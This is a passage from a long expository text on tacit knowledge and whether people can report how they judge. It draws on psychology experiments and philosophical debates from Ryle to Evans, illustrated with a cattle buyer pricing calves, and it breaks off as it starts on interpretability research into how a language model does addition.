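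Practice limits what thinking aloud can reveal, because merged steps and remembered answers leave little in working memory to report. Asking people immediately after they finish does not always produce an accurate account either. Siegler and Stern questioned second graders right after each problem, and at first most of the children still described a method they had not used.

### What to ask the cattle buyer

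A buyer can't easily think aloud at a sale, but he could do so while a researcher plays him a recording of one. Suppose that when the 585-lb calves come in at $131.50, he mutters "seven eighty, bit less, seven seventy." This would suggest that he started from a remembered price. If he said "seven eighty-nine, twenty off" instead, he probably rounded the weight to 600 lb. The buyer doesn't have to explain how he calculates, because the researcher works out the procedure from the numbers he mutters, much as she would from his errors.

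Other questions ask more of him.

| Question | What he needs in order to answer | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "What numbers did you just have in your head?" | The last few seconds | True, though there may have been only one number |
| "Did you look at the weight on the scale?" | What he attended to | Usually true |
| "Why do you take off 20?" | The origin of an old habit | A good reason, perhaps not the original one |
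| "How much do you add for a long back?" | A pattern across hundreds of lots | Uncertain |
| "Would you have bid more if they had come in first?" | A sale that never took place | A guess |

A neighbour who asks "How did you get that?" could be asking for the numbers or for a justification, and a polite buyer will probably give the justification. If the neighbour asks for the numbers within a few seconds of the calculation, the answer will be less complete but more reliable.

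### A sugar factory that people could run but not describe

The buyer's own pricing rule is unknown, so nobody can mark his answers right or wrong. Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent avoided this difficulty by inventing the system that people had to learn. Participants ran a simulated sugar factory, in which they chose the number of workers for each period and tried to keep output at 9,000 tons. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the rule behind it:

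new output = 2 × workers − previous output

Workers are measured in hundreds and output in thousands of tons, and both range from 1 to 12. Suppose output is 6,000 tons and the participant hires 800 workers. The new output is 2 × 8 − 6 = 10, or 10,000 tons. If he keeps 800 workers, output falls to 6,000 tons on the next turn, then returns to 10,000. On about two thirds of the turns, the computer also shifted the result up or down by 1,000 tons, which made the pattern hard to spot.

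Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, found that practice made people better at controlling such systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Explaining the system to them improved their answers, but it improved their control only if they also had to talk through their decisions as they worked. People who controlled the system well answered the questions somewhat worse than people who controlled it badly. Many psychologists took this as evidence for two kinds of learning, one of which produces skill without knowledge the learner can put into words.

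Berry herself helped to propose a simpler explanation for the last result. The factory has 144 combinations of previous output and workforce. A participant who reaches 9,000 tons and stays nearby sees only a few of them, while one who keeps missing sees many more. The questionnaire asks about combinations from across the whole range, such as what happens when output is 6,000 tons and the workforce rises to 900 (output goes to 12,000 tons). A good controller may never have been in that situation. When Buchner and colleagues ran the task again with 38 students, they counted between 9 and 28 different combinations per student in the first 30 turns. Across their two experiments, better controllers had met fewer combinations, and students who had met more answered more questions.

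The students in the first of these experiments averaged 5 correct answers out of 12, when guessing would have produced no more than 3, so they had some knowledge of the system. An explanation of the rule might not improve control simply because the rule gives the output for a known workforce, while the participant has to choose the workforce. To do that, he must reverse the rule each time, adding 9 to the previous output and halving the result.

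A fairer test is to ask people for advice instead of predictions, since they can then talk about the situations they know. In "Insight without Awareness" (1989), William Stanley and colleagues periodically stopped people practising the task to have them record instructions, which were then given to beginners. The instructions eventually helped, but the people giving them had improved at the task well before they could give useful advice. "Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?" (1997) discusses how hard it is to establish whether knowledge is explicit, then returns to the question with the same factory.

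### Tests that miss what people know

Ben Newell and David Shanks focused on that difficulty in "Unconscious Influences on Decision Making" (2014). They argued that psychologists had often declared people unaware on the basis of poor tests. In their view, a good test covers the knowledge people actually used, is given as soon as possible, produces reliable results, and is sensitive enough to detect knowledge held with little confidence.

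One of their main examples was a gambling game with four decks of cards. Two decks pay large prizes but lose money overall, and the other two pay smaller prizes but make money overall. In a 1997 study, players started to favour the good decks before they could say how the game worked, and the researchers credited an unconscious bodily signal. But they had asked only broad questions, such as what players knew and felt about the game. When Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players in 2004 to rate each deck and estimate its winnings, those who were choosing well could nearly always say which decks were better.

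Newell and Shanks also doubted that the stocking study showed an unconscious influence. Position may have mattered only because it set the order in which people looked. If a shopper kept the latest pair unless an earlier one had been better, she was comparing quality, and she was right to say that position wasn't her reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, makes a related objection: people who cite the study as evidence against introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper may know that the last pair looked best to her without knowing why it did.

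The amount of choice blindness a study finds also depends on the test. Johansson and colleagues relied mainly on participants to report the switches unprompted, and they accept that participants would probably have identified more switches if forced to choose between the two photographs. They had no doubt that most participants would have noticed the trick at once if told to look for it. They argue that people don't watch for tricks in ordinary conversation, and they wanted to know what people notice in everyday life.

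More searching questions can suggest the answer. When Nisbett and Wilson asked their students directly whether the word pairs had affected them, about a third said yes. For some words, no students reported an effect, but for one word, more than twice as many reported an effect as could have been affected.

In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. If they were stuck, he walked past and set one cord swinging. Usually within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned his hint. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them said that this hint had helped and the swinging cord had not. Anyone who questions a cattle buyer closely could include a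 similar decoy, such as a cue that his past bids show he ignores.

### How well people know their own cue weights

Researchers can also use policy capturing to check a judge's own account of his weights. The buyer whose estimates rose by 21.25 lb for each inch of girth and 13.75 lb for each inch of length might say that he counts the two equally. In the equation, girth has about 61% of the total weight rather than the 50% he claimed, so he would be off by about 11 percentage points.

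Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed such comparisons in 1971, mostly with clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, and found serious discrepancies. Judges tended to overrate the minor cues and underrate the few they relied on most. In a small study Slovic published with two colleagues the next year, more experienced brokers described their own weights less accurately, as one would expect if people lose awareness of the steps with practice. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that judges' reports were related to the equations at all. They suspected that judges were repeating what their training had told them to consider, and suggested asking each judge how a colleague weighs the same cues. If that answer predicts the judge's own weights as well as his report about himself does, his report contains nothing he could have learned only by introspection.

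People may also know how much weight they give each factor but find it hard to express this in numbers. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty had students judge a series of cases, fitted an equation to each student's judgments, and later showed the students their own weights among those of others. Many more picked out their own than would have by guessing, even though earlier studies had found people poor at stating their weights. But a student might recognise a set of weights because it matches her idea of herself, without having observed how she judged.

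The strongest evidence that people know how they weigh attributes comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked people to make 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three shortcuts: deciding on one attribute alone, giving equal weight to every attribute they considered, or looking only at which home was better on an attribute and not by how much. Older studies had assumed that everyone uses graded weights and adds up the results, but only about 40% of these participants did. Fitting that model to everyone would have made some accurate reports look wrong.

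The weights people reported correlated with the fitted weights at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Half the people choosing homes had used a single attribute and only had to name it, but the average correlations for everyone else were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% got the whole method right, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

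Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's test. They showed observers another person's choices and paid them according to how accurately they worked out that person's weights. The people who had made the choices received no such bonus but still did better, by 0.17 for the homes and 0.25 for the films. They therefore knew something the observers did not, but they need not have learned it through introspection. A woman who knows that she always hates small flats has an advantage over a stranger, even if she noticed nothing while choosing. Observers similar in age and background to the person they were judging did no better than other observers, which is some evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

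The result surprised specialists. When Morris and colleagues described the homes study to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44, and senior faculty predicted 0.32. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the attributes were already named and laid out in a table, and participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. A cattle buyer has to pick out the cues himself, and nobody tells him to pay attention to how he does it.

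In a student thesis on food choice, Farber (2026) found much less insight. Only 12.9% of 471 people gave their top ranking to the attribute that had most influenced their choices. Guessing among the nine attributes would be right about 11% of the time. But each person made only 27 choices, which is not many for estimating nine weights, so some people may have ranked the right attribute first and been marked wrong because the estimates were inaccurate.

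### Cunningham's model

A person who does not know how much weight he gives each piece of information may still have to correct for those weights. Cunningham (2013) models this situation mathematically in *Biases and Implicit Knowledge*. In his model, a quick automatic system has information that a slower reflective system lacks, and the reflective system sees only the automatic system's answer. Many other theories of bias assume that the reflective system can use all the available information and that the automatic system uses only part of it.

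He compares this to bidding for packets of baseball cards with one's sister. She remembers what every card is worth but can't recognise a forgery. Her brother, say, can recognise forgeries but doesn't remember the prices, and she tells him only what she thinks the whole packet is worth. When he sees that one card is a fake, he knows that her figure is too high but not by how much. In symbols:

automatic estimate = E[v | x, α]

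reflective estimate = E[v | x, z, automatic estimate]

ideal estimate = E[v | x, z, α]

E[v | …] means the best estimate of the value v given the information listed. Both systems have x, the cards in the packet. Only the automatic system has α, the remembered prices, and only the reflective system has z, the knowledge of which cards are fake. The bias that remains after careful thought is the reflective estimate minus the ideal one.

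A buyer judging weight by eye is in much the same position. Suppose a calf with a thick winter coat looks to him like 620 lb. He knows the coat makes it look heavier, but not whether his eye has added 10 lb or 40 lb. If both seem equally likely, his best correction is 25 lb, which leaves him off by 15 lb either way. Thinking harder won't help, because he has no conscious access to the amount his eye added. Cunningham uses this to explain why large rewards seldom make biases disappear. If people were just failing to use information they could reach, a big enough reward should remove the bias.

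Comparing cases helps people see what influences their judgements. If a buyer guesses that an unclipped calf weighs 620 lb, and a clipped calf of the same build then looks like 580 lb, he learns that the coat added 40 lb to his first guess and can correct it. A researcher would work out the coat's effect in the same way, by comparing the buyer's two guesses. Similarly, people often judge two cases inconsistently when they see them separately but consistently when they see them side by side. The model also predicts that people will get better at correcting themselves as they judge more cases, and that they will be poor at predicting their own future judgements.

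Cunningham models how people make judgements, not how they explain them, and he supports the model mainly by showing that it fits known results. If the model is right, a person is hardly better able to explain why he gave a figure than an attentive observer of his judgements, and his main advantage is that he has seen far more of those judgements.

### What makes a report likely to be true

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain their own responses accurately when the real cause is easy to notice, seems likely to have had that effect, and has few equally plausible rivals. For example, a man who has just been hit by a stranger knows why he dislikes the stranger. People should also do well when their work teaches them what to look for and keeps correcting them, as a car mechanic's work does in distinguishing ignition trouble from carburettor trouble.

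Cattle auctions often lack these conditions. A pen of calves may look heavier because the calves before them were small, but the order of the lots seems too trivial for a buyer to mention. He may lose interest in a lot because a rival he respects has not bid, but people tend to overlook things that did not happen, so he is more likely to mention the calves' feet. The longer someone waits to ask him for his reasons, the closer his answer will be to what any buyer would say.

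The buyer's confidence doesn't help much in deciding whether to believe him. Of the people who missed every switched photograph, 84% said they would have noticed such a switch. In the study by Morris and colleagues, people who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate about their choices than anyone else.

A cattle buyer's account of his own judgement is most informative when another buyer would not have given the same account. A buyer who says he pays more for thick calves may only be repeating what everyone in the trade says, even if the sale records confirm it. But if he says he marks down calves with white faces, which his neighbours don't do, and his prices on fifty lots confirm it, he knows something about his own judgement, though he may have learned it by looking back over his purchases.

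## What it means to follow a rule one cannot state

A buyer who marks down calves with white faces leaves a pattern in his sale prices, whether or not he knows it, but the pattern does not show that he is following a rule. A dropped stone's fall fits a formula, though the stone does not use the formula. When the buyer prices a calf at $769 and can only say that he knows, his answer fits the rule that cost is weight times price. Philosophers disagree about what else must be true for him to be following that rule.

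### Ryle's regress

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the distinction between knowing how and knowing that famous in a 1946 address, *Knowing How and Knowing That*, and in his book *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He was attacking what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that a person acts intelligently by first considering a proposition (a statement that is true or false) about how to act and then applying it. For the cattle buyer, the proposition might be that the cost per head is the weight in hundredweight times the bid.

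Ryle argued in his 1949 book that this view leads to an infinite regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* quotes the argument and notes that philosophers dispute how best to reconstruct it.

1. Suppose that to do anything intelligently, a person must first consider a proposition about how to do it, and must consider it intelligently.
2. Considering a proposition is itself something a person does, and he can do it well or badly. The buyer might think of a rule for sheep, or think of the right rule too late.
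3. So before he considers his rule, he must consider another proposition, about how to consider rules intelligently.
4. Considering that proposition requires yet another one, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can complete an endless series before acting, but people do act intelligently. The supposition is therefore false.

Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes a similar argument about instructions. To follow instructions that involve a screwdriver, a person must already know what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If that skill also depended on instructions, the person would need further instructions for applying those. So at least some skills must work without instructions.

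Ryle also borrowed a puzzle from Lewis Carroll that applies to the sale ring. An apprentice may agree that the calves weigh 5.85 hundredweight, that the bid is $131.50, and that the cost is the weight times the bid, but still not produce a figure. If his teacher adds that anyone who has a weight and a bid should multiply them, he can agree with that too and still have no figure. He lacks the ability to multiply, and agreeing with another truth won't give it to him.

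Ryle himself took knowing how to be an ability made up of many dispositions, or tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. He also separated skill from mere habit, which Bäckström and Gustafsson think his readers often overlook. Someone who says "seven seventy" whenever he sees a calf has a habit, whereas a skilled buyer notices his slips, copes with an odd lot and learns from one sale to the next. By this standard the silent buyer follows the rule, because he shows it in how he prices cattle and doesn't have to recite it. But any of the four procedures he might be using would meet the standard, so we can't use it to work out which one he uses.

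### Knowing that something is a way to do it

Most philosophers accepted Ryle's distinction for half a century. Then, in *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that "knowing how" is a kind of "knowing that".

They replied to the regress by denying that a person must consider a proposition before using what he knows. Their later paper *Skill* quotes an example from the philosopher Carl Ginet. When Ginet leaves a room, he turns the knob and pushes the door automatically. He uses his knowledge that the door opens that way without putting the proposition into words, even silently. If using knowledge requires no separate act of considering it, the regress never starts.

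Their positive account begins with grammar. To know where the scale is, or when the sale starts, is to know the answer to a question. Knowing how to do something should then also be knowing an answer:

S knows how to F if and only if, for some way w, S knows that w is a way for S to F.

This seems too easy to satisfy. A beginner watching a buyer at work could point at him and truly say, "That is a way for me to price a calf," without being able to price one. Stanley and Williamson therefore added that the person must know the way under a *practical mode of presentation*, which means thinking of it as one does when doing it. They compared this with knowledge about oneself. A man who sees in a mirror that somebody's trousers are on fire will act differently once he realises they are his, though both thoughts are about the same man. The silent buyer could know in this practical way that *this*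 is how to price a calf, even if he had no other words for the method.

Many critics think the account fails here. If thinking of a way practically just means being able to do it, then the ability explains the buyer's skill and Ryle was largely right. If it means something less, it is hard to see what the buyer has that the beginner lacks. Stanley and Williamson can answer that someone may know how to do a thing without being able to do it, since a pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that many philosophers who accepted Ryle's distinction may have confused knowing how with being able. But this answer does not explain what a practical mode of presentation is.

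Others object to the evidence. Alva Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, argues that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously. English grammar is a doubtful guide to the mind, and other languages describe skills differently. Ian Rumfitt pointed out that French speakers say *il sait nager*, "he knows to swim". The French has no word for "how", so there is no obvious question that the swimmer knows the answer to.

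Philosophers also dispute whether modern intellectualists have answered Ryle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* argues that they beg the question when they explain intelligence by inner states of grasping propositions, since Ryle doubted that such states could explain it. Williams (2008), in *Propositional knowledge and know-how*, concludes that only some know-how consists in propositional knowledge. That seems right for the cattle trade, where a buyer can learn the limits on a price card as facts but may have to look at cattle to learn to judge their weight.

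Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, their account doesn't identify the buyer's procedure. He may know that multiplying is one way to price a calf and that adding $2.93 with each bid is another, but he could use either one or remember the price.

### Polanyi's cyclist

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, coined the term "tacit knowledge". In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he summed it up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. Sajber explains in *Habituation in the Tacit Dimension* that tacit knowing, for Polanyi, always relates two terms, the particulars and the meaningful whole they make up. A person attends *from* the particulars *to* the whole. We recognise a friend by attending from the features to the face, and usually cannot say which features we relied on. In the same way, a cattle buyer attends from a calf's back, coat and walk to the whole animal, and sees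 a 600-lb calf.

A person may be unable to specify the particulars he relies on because he never noticed them. Or he may be able to pick them out, but only by focusing on them instead of using them to grasp the whole, which he then loses sight of. Polanyi's example was a pianist who shifts her attention to her fingers and has to stop playing. Similarly, a buyer who focuses on the width of a calf's back can describe it well enough, but he is no longer judging the calf as a whole.

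In his earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi worked out the rule by which cyclists keep their balance. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the curve brings the bicycle upright again. For a given lean, the curve should be tighter at low speeds:

radius of the curve = speed² ÷ (g × tan(lean))

A cyclist leaning 5 degrees at 5 metres per second needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half the speed, the radius falls to about 7 metres. Hardly any cyclists know this relationship between lean, speed and radius.

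Any bicycle in a steady turn has to fit the formula, because otherwise it would fall over, so the fit does not show that cyclists follow the rule unconsciously. The formula would fit equally well if the rider were reacting to the pull of the handlebars or to a feeling in his stomach. It describes what a successful rider must achieve but not how he achieves it, and "weight times price" describes the buyer's correct answers in the same way.

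Polanyi thought that even a stated rule depends on tacit knowledge. *Introduction* (2014), the opening chapter of a book on the subject, quotes his remark that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". To use a formula, a person has to understand it and see where it applies, which Ryle's apprentice couldn't do.

### What somebody could write down

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that Polanyi made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps people from putting it into words. The table adds examples from the cattle trade.

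| Kind | What it is | Could somebody write it down? | In the cattle trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Things people could describe if someone made the effort | Yes | A running total that nobody has asked about |
| Somatic | Things a body or brain can do but its owner cannot describe | Scientists might, though the owner could seldom use the result | Seeing that a calf weighs about 600 lb |
| Collective | Knowledge that belongs to a society, such as the rules of a language | Collins thinks nobody knows how | Telling whether a rival's nod is a bid or a greeting |

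Collins also used the bicycle example. Balancing is somatic, and a cyclist can't steer by the formula mostly because he would have to apply it too quickly. On a small asteroid with little gravity, a bicycle would topple so slowly that the rider could look up the formula and steer by it. Riding in traffic also takes collective knowledge, because the rider has to know what other people on the road expect of him, and that varies from place to place. *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of his work, reports that Collins calls individuals parasites who feed on knowledge located in society. A buyer who stayed away from sales for ten years would still be able to multiply, but he might misjudge what other buyers would now pay for a black calf.

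The buyer's calculation looks relational, since a patient questioner could help him say which of the four procedures he uses. If practice has merged his steps or replaced them with remembered answers, part of the obstacle is somatic, because he can't slow the process down enough to observe it, just as the cyclist can't slow his fall. A psychologist might still discover that he recalls a price and subtracts ten dollars, which is easy to write down. A calculation can therefore be somatic for the buyer but clear to an outsider who has studied him.

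*Tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) objects that Collins ties "explicit" to what somebody can explain, and so blurs the difference between a process and knowledge of that process. If a scientist described every nerve signal between the buyer's eye and his nod, she would have explained how he does it, but she might not have stated anything he knows. Similarly, a full account of his digestion would not state anything he knows about digesting. The objection matters most for somatic knowledge, where Collins relies on the scientist's description to show that someone could in principle make the knowledge explicit.

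### Fodor's unconscious instructions and Dreyfus's experts

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor thought inner rules could explain skill, although Ryle's regress seems to rule this out. In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, Fodor (1968) imagined a little man in the head who keeps a library. When someone wants to tie his shoes, the little man takes down the volume on shoe-tying, reads the instructions one by one and presses a button for each movement.

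Fodor knew that a little man inside the head was anatomically absurd. He argued that the instructions provide the explanation, and that the little man only stands in for mental mechanisms that psychologists cannot yet describe. The regress stops because long instructions break down into very simple operations, which the nervous system carries out without consulting further instructions. Similarly, a computer adds two binary digits because of how its circuits are built, without looking up a rule.

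Fodor also denied that doing something well requires a second set of instructions. A man who speaks Latin well does the same thing as a man who speaks it badly, only better, and he learned to by practising. If speaking Latin well had its own instructions, Fodor argued, then doing that well would need instructions too, and the regress would return. So a good buyer and a poor one may have the same instructions for pricing a calf.

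Stich and Nichols describe Fodor's paper as perhaps the earliest philosophical account of explaining people's behaviour by a theory they hold but cannot consciously access. Anderson's theory of skill explains behaviour in this way.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued instead that experts stop relying on rules. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described five stages from novice to expert. A learner driver follows rules that anybody could state, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With experience, he takes in more of the situation and relies less on rules, until he sees what to do because he has met so many similar situations. The builders of expert systems assumed that specialists still used rules they had forgotten. Dreyfus replied that an expert who is asked for his rules has to think back to ones he no longer uses.

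As evidence, the brothers described a test in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, had to add numbers read to him at about one a second while playing chess at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests he was not working through his moves in conscious steps. But Fodor never claimed he would be, and the sums need not have interfered with rules he followed unconsciously. The German second graders who cancelled 5 − 5 without realising it were also using a method they did not report.

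The cyclist's formula also exposes a weakness in Fodor's position, because a set of instructions can give all the buyer's answers and still have nothing to do with what happens in his head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, Fodor later admitted that he was "in trouble" if it is a mistake to give mechanistic answers to what Ryle considered conceptual questions. He then spent a good deal of effort answering Ryle, unsuccessfully in the view of the philosopher Julia Tanney.

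If the disagreement is about what happens inside an expert, the answer should make some difference to what the expert can do, especially in unfamiliar cases. Such cases also help show whether the expert is remembering answers or applying a general compiled rule.

### A hundred sentences

The Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans worked out a test of this kind for language. His paper "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981; reprinted in Bermúdez 2006, *Philosophy of Psychology*) replied to the philosopher Crispin Wright. Wright had asked what could make it true that speakers tacitly know one theory of their language and not another, if both give every sentence the same meaning.

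Evans imagined a tiny language with ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. If *a* names John and *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald. One theory of this language, T1, lists what each of the 100 sentences means. Another, T2, has 21 axioms, or basic statements. Ten specify whom the names stand for, ten specify what the predicates apply to, and one specifies that a sentence is true when its predicate applies to the person named. Together they imply everything on T1's list.

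Someone who tacitly knows T1 has 100 separate dispositions, one for each sentence. Someone who tacitly knows T2 has 20, one for each word. Evans defined the disposition for a name roughly like this:

A speaker tacitly knows that *a* names John if a disposition leads him, whenever he hears *a* with a predicate he tacitly understands, to judge the sentence true if and only if the predicate applies to John.

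He defined the disposition for a predicate in the same way, with the roles of name and predicate exchanged. By a disposition he meant a real state of the speaker that helps to cause all the responses in question, not just a regularity in what the speaker does. Under T2, a single state for *a* helps to cause the speaker's understanding of all ten sentences about John, and two states together account for the understanding of each sentence. Under T1, the speaker's understanding of *Fa* and of *Ga* have separate causes, though both sentences are about John.

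Evans thought that a full account of the speaker's brain would settle which theory is right, but that there could be good evidence without one. Suppose a learner understands the 25 sentences made from five names and five predicates. He then hears a new name, *f*, in only two sentences, *Ff* and *Gf*, in circumstances that make their meaning clear. If he now also understands *Hf*, *If* and *Jf*, which he has never heard, he probably has one state for the name and one for each predicate. A separate disposition for every sentence would not explain why he understands those three.

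Forgetting gives evidence of the same kind. If forgetfulness or brain damage makes a speaker lose all ten sentences about John at once, those sentences probably depended on a shared state. Evans admitted that neither pattern strictly refutes T1. The learner might happen to acquire three separate dispositions at the same moment, but that would be an extraordinary coincidence.

### The same test on two buyers

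Ten weights, from 500 to 680 lb in steps of 20, and ten bids, from $130 to $134.50 in steps of 50 cents, make 100 prices. One buyer has memorised all of them from a table and another multiplies, and both give the right answers at these weights and bids. The memoriser needs 100 states, one for each price, while the multiplier needs only 20, one for each weight and each bid, plus the ability to multiply. Over the wider range of 101 weights and 41 bids considered earlier, the memoriser would need 4,141 states and the multiplier 142.

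A pen of calves then comes in at 637 lb, and the bid is $132. The multiplier works out 6.37 × $132 and gets $840.84. The new weight is easier for him than a new name would be for Evans's learner, because he already knows the digits. The memoriser has no entry for 637 lb. He might say he doesn't know, or give the price for 640 lb, $844.80, which is $3.96 too high.

A cleverer memoriser could start from his prices for 620 and 640 lb, $818.40 and $844.80, and go 17/20 of the way from the first to the second. He would also get exactly $840.84, because cost rises evenly with weight. He now has a general method, but it still depends on his table. If he misremembers the price for 640 lb as $854.80, his answer for 637 lb will be $849.34, which is $8.50 too high. Someone who multiplies would not normally carry a mistake about a 640-lb calf over to a 637-lb one.

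The two men should also make different errors when they forget something. The memoriser may forget what a 580-lb calf costs at $131.50 a hundredweight and still give the right prices at $131 and $132 ($759.80 and $765.60). If the multiplier starts treating 580 lb as 5.6 hundredweight instead of 5.8, he will be wrong at all ten bids, by $26 to $26.90. A neighbour who wrote down both men's answers for a few weeks could tell them apart without asking either for an explanation.

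On Evans's account, a claim about tacit knowledge is therefore a claim about causes. The claim that the buyer tacitly knows how to multiply weights by prices means that some of his answers share a cause, so he will tend to learn them, lose them and get them wrong together. His own explanation may help a researcher decide what to look for, but it cannot settle whether the claim is true, because he may say nothing or sincerely say that he multiplies when he does not. The memoriser's prices all fit the rule "weight times price", but by Evans's standard he does not tacitly know the rule, because he has only learned a table.

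### Davies and the nutrients

Martin Davies developed Evans's idea into the *mirror constraint*. Under this constraint, a speaker tacitly knows a theory only if the causes of their understanding have the same structure as the theory's derivations. If the theory uses one axiom to derive ten sentences, a single state in the speaker should help cause their understanding of all ten.

He also found a case, described in the philosophy blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), that shows why forgetting is not enough to establish tacit knowledge. A speaker stores the meanings of the 100 sentences separately, in a grid of ten rows and ten columns of memory cells. Nutrients reach the cells along the rows and columns. If the supply to one row fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences about John together, as Evans expects of someone who tacitly knows T2. Yet each meaning is still stored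 separately, and the ten are lost together because their cells share a nutrient supply, which has nothing to do with what the sentences mean.

Davies therefore added a test of revision. Suppose the speaker learns that *a* really names Jim. If he has one state for *a*, changing it will change how he understands all ten sentences. If he has ten separate memories, changing one leaves the other nine unchanged, even if they share nutrients. Similarly, a sale barn might start taking 10 lb off every weight for mud. The multiplier subtracts 10 lb before multiplying, so when the bid is $131.50 he prices a 580-lb calf at $749.55 instead of $762.70. The memoriser has to replace 100 prices, unless he starts to calculate.

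Revision can also separate theories that are harder to tell apart. A third theory, T3, has only 20 axioms, because it builds the rule for joining names and predicates into the axiom for each predicate. Davies asked in the subtitle of his 1987 paper whether "a 5% difference" can matter, and he thought it could. A speaker with a separate joining rule could presumably change how all ten predicates work by revising that one rule, while a speaker without it would have to make ten changes.

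The blog's writer isn't convinced, because if an accident of plumbing can imitate the pattern of loss, some other accident might imitate the pattern of revision. Davies needs to explain what makes a cause depend on the information stored and not merely on where it is stored, and the writer doubts that he can. The problem is less serious for a researcher at a sale barn, who can combine several tests. A cattle buyer is unlikely to have a mechanism that imitates the multiplier on all of them. Still, no single pattern of answers proves that the buyer uses the rule.

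### Whether this is knowledge at all

Wright accepted that evidence about learning and loss would be highly significant but doubted that it favours T2. In *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986), he suggested keeping the plain list of 100 meanings and adding claims about causes, such as that the same brain state is involved whenever the speaker understands a sentence containing *a*. This would predict the same learning and forgetting as T2 without saying that the speaker tacitly knows whom *a* names. One could treat the buyer the same way, listing 100 prices and noting which ones share a cause.

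Wright also noticed that Evans counts 20 states for a theory with 21 axioms. The axiom for joining names and predicates has no state of its own, since anyone with the other 20 dispositions already understands the combinations. The definitions are also circular, because tacit knowledge of names is defined using tacit knowledge of predicates, and vice versa. Wright granted that this reflects how we ordinarily think about understanding words, but he still wanted a description of each disposition that did not depend on the others.

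As an alternative, Wright proposed a comparison with homing pigeons. A theorist could write a program that takes in what a pigeon senses and gives the direction home, and biologists could then find out whether pigeons embody such a program. They could do this without supposing that a pigeon *knows* the program or that each line of it has its own state in the pigeon's brain. Wright admitted that somebody would still have to explain what it means for an animal to embody information.

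Evans agreed that his states are not beliefs. He compared them with a rat that avoids a food which once made it sick. The rat can show its "belief" that the food is poisonous only by not eating it. A person who believes the same thing can also warn their family, feed the food to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up resistance. A belief can combine with other beliefs to serve any number of purposes, whereas tacit knowledge of a grammar shows itself only in speaking and understanding the language. Stephen Stich, in another paper in Bermúdez's collection, calls such states *subdoxastic*, or below the level of belief. He notes that they are inaccessible to consciousness and largely cut off from a person's reasoning, and he suspects that this is more than a coincidence.

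The blog post concludes that what Evans describes "isn't any form of knowledge". On this view, knowledge involves concepts and reasons that the person can grasp, and a speaker may not grasp the axioms that a theorist uses to describe him. Tests of learning, loss and revision can show that the theorist has described the right causes, but they do not answer this objection.

The objection is stronger for some buyers than for others. Suppose a buyer adds $2.93 per calf for every 50-cent rise in the bid on 585-lb calves, without being aware of it. If a neighbour asks how much more all 80 calves would cost after a 50-cent rise, and the buyer quickly says about $234, he may be using the same figure for a different purpose, as he could with an ordinary belief. If he has to start again from the weight and the price, the $2.93 may be something he can use only while the auctioneer is calling bids. It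 would then be more like the rat's aversion, even though it gives him the right price every time.

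## How a language model adds, and how it says it adds

Evans thought that a full account of a speaker's brain would show which theory the speaker tacitly knows. Nobody can switch off a buyer's memory of what a 580-lb calf costs to see which of his other prices change, but researchers can do something close to this with a language model, because everything inside it is a number they can read and change before running the model again.

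### Inside a forward pass

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or short strings of digits. A *forward pass* is one run of its network, which produces the next token. The network turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and the rest of the layer works on the information at each position. After the last layer, every possible next token has a score. If the answer to a sum is a single token, the model has to do the whole sum in one forward pass, without writing out any steps.

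To trace what happens in between, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network to imitate the parts of the model's layers that process each position separately. The model's own units usually respond to many unrelated things, but the second network's units, called *features*, more often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features activate which others. Because the graph describes the second network, they treated it as a hypothesis about the original model. They tested it by reversing a feature's effect in the original model and checking whether the answer changed as expected from the graph.

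### Two pathways to 95

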